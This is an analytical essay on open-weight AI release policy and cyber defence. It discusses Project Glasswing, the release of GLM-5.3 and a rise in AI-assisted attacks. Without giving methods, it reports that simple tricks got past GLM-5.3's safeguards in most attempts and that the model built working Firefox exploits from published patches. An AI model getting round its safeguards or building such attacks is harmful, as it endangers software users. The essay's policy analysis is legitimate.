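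### If Chinese companies stopped publishing

The lag also depends on whether companies with strong models choose to publish them, and the best open models are now mostly Chinese. By Raschka's figures, the leading Chinese open model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3 and the leading American one was 177 days behind, so the lag would have been nearly twice as long without the Chinese releases.

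Beijing may reduce the supply of open-weight models, for example if its final export rules require a licence to publish a new one. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop releasing them. A free model attracts users and attention, but it lets other firms sell access to it without paying for the training. In April, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed models, and noted that Meta, once the main American advocate of open weights, had also been backing away from them.

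Companies have also moved towards open release. The Chinese company Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after the success of R1, and Mozilla reports that a large American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. An attacker needs only one of these companies to publish. A government would take a considerable risk by planning its defences on the assumption that Chinese releases will stop, since a single new release could shorten the lag by months.

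### What defenders did with five months

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use a delay for defence. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so they could look for flaws in important software. Within weeks they found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic rated as serious. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

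TechBriefly (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, ten times as many as a weaker Claude model had found in an earlier version. Mozilla's fixes protect all Firefox users, including those who will never have access to Mythos Preview. A fairly small group of defenders can therefore do a lot of good when the software they fix is widely used. This favours a period of early access for defenders over immediate open release or keeping a model from everyone.

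Once a flaw is found, someone still has to fix it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that by May 22 Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and that they were known to have fixed only 97, or 6%. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for outsiders to check its claims. The 6% figure is weak evidence of a problem, because it dates from less than two months into the project, and maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But many maintainers are volunteers, and a model that finds flaws faster than they can fix them mostly adds to their backlog.

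The head start ended in late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights under a licence with almost no conditions. It had delayed the release for two weeks while selected security companies tested the model, which is very little time given how slowly organisations install even urgent fixes. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and concluded that attackers now had models similar to Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's index also puts GLM-5.3 only slightly below Mythos Preview (160 against 165).

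Defenders' own repairs can also help attackers. The Firefox team publishes code changes before users receive the update, so anyone can study a fix and work out which flaw it closes. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks required only that a user click a link. As defenders repair more flaws, they publish more fixes that attackers can study, so a project like Glasswing also has to shorten the time between writing a fix and getting it onto people's computers.

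Anthropic's figures show how many flaws were found, but not how many attacks were prevented. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how often attackers broke into software that the partners had scanned with how often they broke into similar software that the partners hadn't. Until somebody does this, Glasswing is good evidence that defenders can use a few months productively, but it only weakly indicates how much safer anyone is.

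### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

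The rise began just after the release of GLM-5.3, but the timing alone doesn't show that the model caused it. GLM-5.2 had been available since June, and when it came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported researchers' fears that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper. Withholding weights would not have stopped all of these attackers, because some were using resold access to models that had never left their developers' servers, so identity checks on customers matter too.

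Supporters of restriction can reasonably point out that the attackers used cheap open models because they were easy to get. These attackers look like the opportunistic ones Commey describes, for whom release makes the most difference. A delay of several more months might have spared many victims.

The NCSC's judgement that ordinary precautions work is stronger support for adaptation. Those precautions protect against a model from any country, whether or not its weights are public, and they remain useful after the next release. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors is unwinnable and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. If the lag that Epoch AI measured for gaming chips still holds, that could happen by mid-2027. But the NCSC was describing the attacks of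 one autumn, and its finding is weak evidence about what attackers could do with a much better model, or about pathogens, against which few ordinary precautions exist.

The evidence for open release is thinner. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and Hugging Face did use its predecessor to investigate a break-in. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies in the same article that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. If the NCSC is right, a hospital could stop most current attacks without keeping up with the gang, by installing fixes promptly and following other standard advice. But WannaCry showed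 that hospitals don't always do this.
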